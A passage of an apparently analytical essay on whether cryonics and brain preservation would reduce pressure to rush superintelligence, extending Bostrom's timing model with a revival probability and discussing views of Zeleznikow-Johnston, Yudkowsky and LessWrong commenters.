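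Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that a big gamble on superintelligence can look reasonable to people who will otherwise certainly die. If dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine, he argues, society would feel less pressure to take that gamble. Preservation could store them while researchers made AI safe. He wants more money for testing whether preservation works and for making it cheap, and thinks a tiny fraction of what investors put into AI companies would make a difference.

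He also complains that Bostrom dismissed preservation as "arcane", which isn't quite right. Bostrom left cryonics out, but it isn't among the arcane subjects he set aside, such as aliens and the simulation hypothesis.

Adding preservation to the simple model is easy. The following calculation is original and comes from neither author. Suppose that without superintelligence, people live another 40 years, are preserved, and have a probability p of being revived for 1,400 more. Never launching is then worth 40 + 1,400p years. Launching now is still worth (1 − x) × 1,400, so the threshold becomes

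x = 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 − p, or about 97.1% − p.

Each percentage point increase in p lowers the acceptable extinction risk by one percentage point. The table also shows how preservation changes the best length of time to wait before launch in Bostrom's basic timing model, assuming that safety research removes 10% of the risk each year and that there is no discounting. In these two columns, people who die during the wait have a probability p of revival if the launch succeeds, and none if it fails.

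| Chance of revival (p) | Extinction risk below which launching now beats never launching | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 5% | 92.1% | 13 months | 9.9 years |
| 25% | 72.1% | 3.2 years | 12.4 years |
| 50% | 47.1% | 7.4 years | 17.3 years |

The value of p has to account for everything that could go wrong, including dying far from any provider. It will usually be lower in the threshold column than in the other two, because reviving people without superintelligence would be harder.

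Preservation is a much better argument for a pause than for a permanent ban. For someone who puts the extinction risk at 20%, never launching AGI becomes the better choice only if the chance of revival is above 77%. But a 25% chance of revival would be enough to make the same person wait more than three years instead of eight months.

The effect on waiting is largest for people already in storage. If their provider has a 1% chance of failing each year, they should want AI developers to hold off until the risk is below about 9%. A living 80-year-old has a much higher chance of dying each year and so would accept a launch at 36% risk. Preservation could therefore give some of the people with the most to gain from speed good reasons to be patient, but only if they trust it. An 80-year-old who gives preservation a 25% chance of working should still want a launch at any risk below about 30%.

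One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the reasoning behind the 97% threshold also applies to cryonics. If a 3% chance of a very long life is worth a 97% chance of death, there is a strong argument for cryonics, even for someone who thinks it will almost certainly fail. Cryonics is the better bet at those odds, because the person lives out their remaining 40 years first and nobody else dies if it doesn't work.

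### Yudkowsky on cryonics and the race to AGI

Yudkowsky recommended cryonics long before anyone was racing to build AGI. In his 2010 essay *Normal Cryonics*, he presented it as a sensible precaution for a family, and his argument had nothing to do with the speed of AI development.

According to Bostrom, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, but only after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Most people alive today could die of old age during that delay. Yudkowsky has since said that cryonics is a better answer to the fear of death than racing to AGI.

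Yudkowsky can justify a ban without cryonics because he is almost certain of extinction, and a risk above 97% rules out an immediate launch even in Bostrom's simplest model. Cryonics matters more to the case for a ban among people who put the risk at 20% or 50%. They could reasonably favor either launching soon or waiting, and a ban would mean giving up a good chance of survival.

Preservation also makes the ban less harsh for people who would die during it. Without preservation, a 75-year-old has practically no chance of living to see a cure under a ban. Preservation gives them some chance, although the chance shrinks as the ban gets longer.

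### Would it slow anyone down?

The biggest practical problem is that almost nobody is preserved. About 500 people are in storage, roughly as many as die worldwide in four minutes. The p in the table is an average over everyone who dies during the wait, so if 1% of them were preserved and each had a 25% chance of revival, p would be 0.25%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would lengthen the best wait by about a week.

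Preserving everyone who dies would cost about $2.8 trillion a year, assuming 62 million preservations at the $45,000 that Sparks charges for a brain. The price would presumably fall at that scale, but providers would still have to reach people in time, including those who die suddenly or in countries without reliable hospitals.

Low demand may be a bigger obstacle than technology. One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* saw a "somewhat decent chance" that existing methods had been good enough for decades, yet pointed out that hardly anyone uses them. People dislike the idea of leaving their society and waking up in another one. The participant agreed that progress in cryonics would be a good reason for people to accept a slower AI timeline, but thought progress in longevity medicine would be a better one because more people would want it. This seems right,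 since most patients would take a pill that slowed aging without first having to change their minds about death.

If p is low, most of the urgency remains even for people who sign up. niplav's estimates give a member who dies about a 3% chance of coming back. Using that figure for everyone lowers the threshold from 97% to 94% and lengthens the best wait from a 20% risk by only three months. Physicians' median estimate of about 25% would change both numbers much more, but it was for a patient whose brain was preserved almost perfectly, which few people can count on now. Better preservation would therefore weaken the case for rushing as much as wider preservation would.

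Some people want cures for reasons that preservation doesn't address. One supporter of faster AI also favoured cryonics, but thought it inadequate for saving the people they cared about. They added that even if it worked, everyone would still have to go through the illness and decline of old age first. The model counts only years of life, so it leaves out this suffering and the grief of families who might wait decades for someone to come back.

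Zeleznikow-Johnston largely concedes another objection, that fear of death isn't what drives the race to AGI. The people who run the leading AI companies are mostly middle-aged and can expect to live for decades, so reaching AGI a year sooner makes little difference to their own survival. He considers money and power much more likely motives. But he thinks the argument still matters because the companies can use it in public, where "people are dying" sounds far better than a wish to control the most powerful technology in history.

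If so, preservation would have to change the minds of voters and politicians. That would be difficult while most of them think it can't work, since an option they consider hopeless won't make them feel safer. The demand for speed could also grow. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, predicts a wider public debate about rushing to AGI once AI starts to produce very promising medical results. It adds that many Western politicians are old and so have an extra incentive to hurry.

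There is some evidence that the fear of death matters outside the companies. *Alex P's Shortform* reports that people in longevity circles very commonly expect AI to cure aging and dismiss worries about its safety. Alex P thinks real progress against aging would make them more willing to slow AI down. These are one person's impressions of a small group, but preservation would probably have the most influence on this group, because its members already take radical life extension seriously.

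The same wish to live forever can also lead people to support rushing to AGI. *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a pseudonymous 2023 LessWrong post, is an unusually frank example. Its author wanted to balance caution and recklessness so that AI would arrive at the last possible moment that still saved the author and the people close to them. Someone who thinks this way accepts some risk to everyone else for a chance at immortality. A preservation method they trusted would let them wait longer for AI, perhaps decades longer.

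But promoting preservation could also make more people want superintelligence. It spreads the idea that death is a technical problem, and AI is the most obvious tool for solving it. Families of preserved people might push for whatever technology would revive their relatives soonest, even though the preserved people would be better off waiting. Nobody has measured whether signing up for cryonics makes someone more or less willing to slow AI down, so the direction of the effect is a guess.

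For anyone who cares even a little about future generations, preservation is also a fairly minor reason to wait. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, which is longer than even a 50% chance of revival would justify. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.
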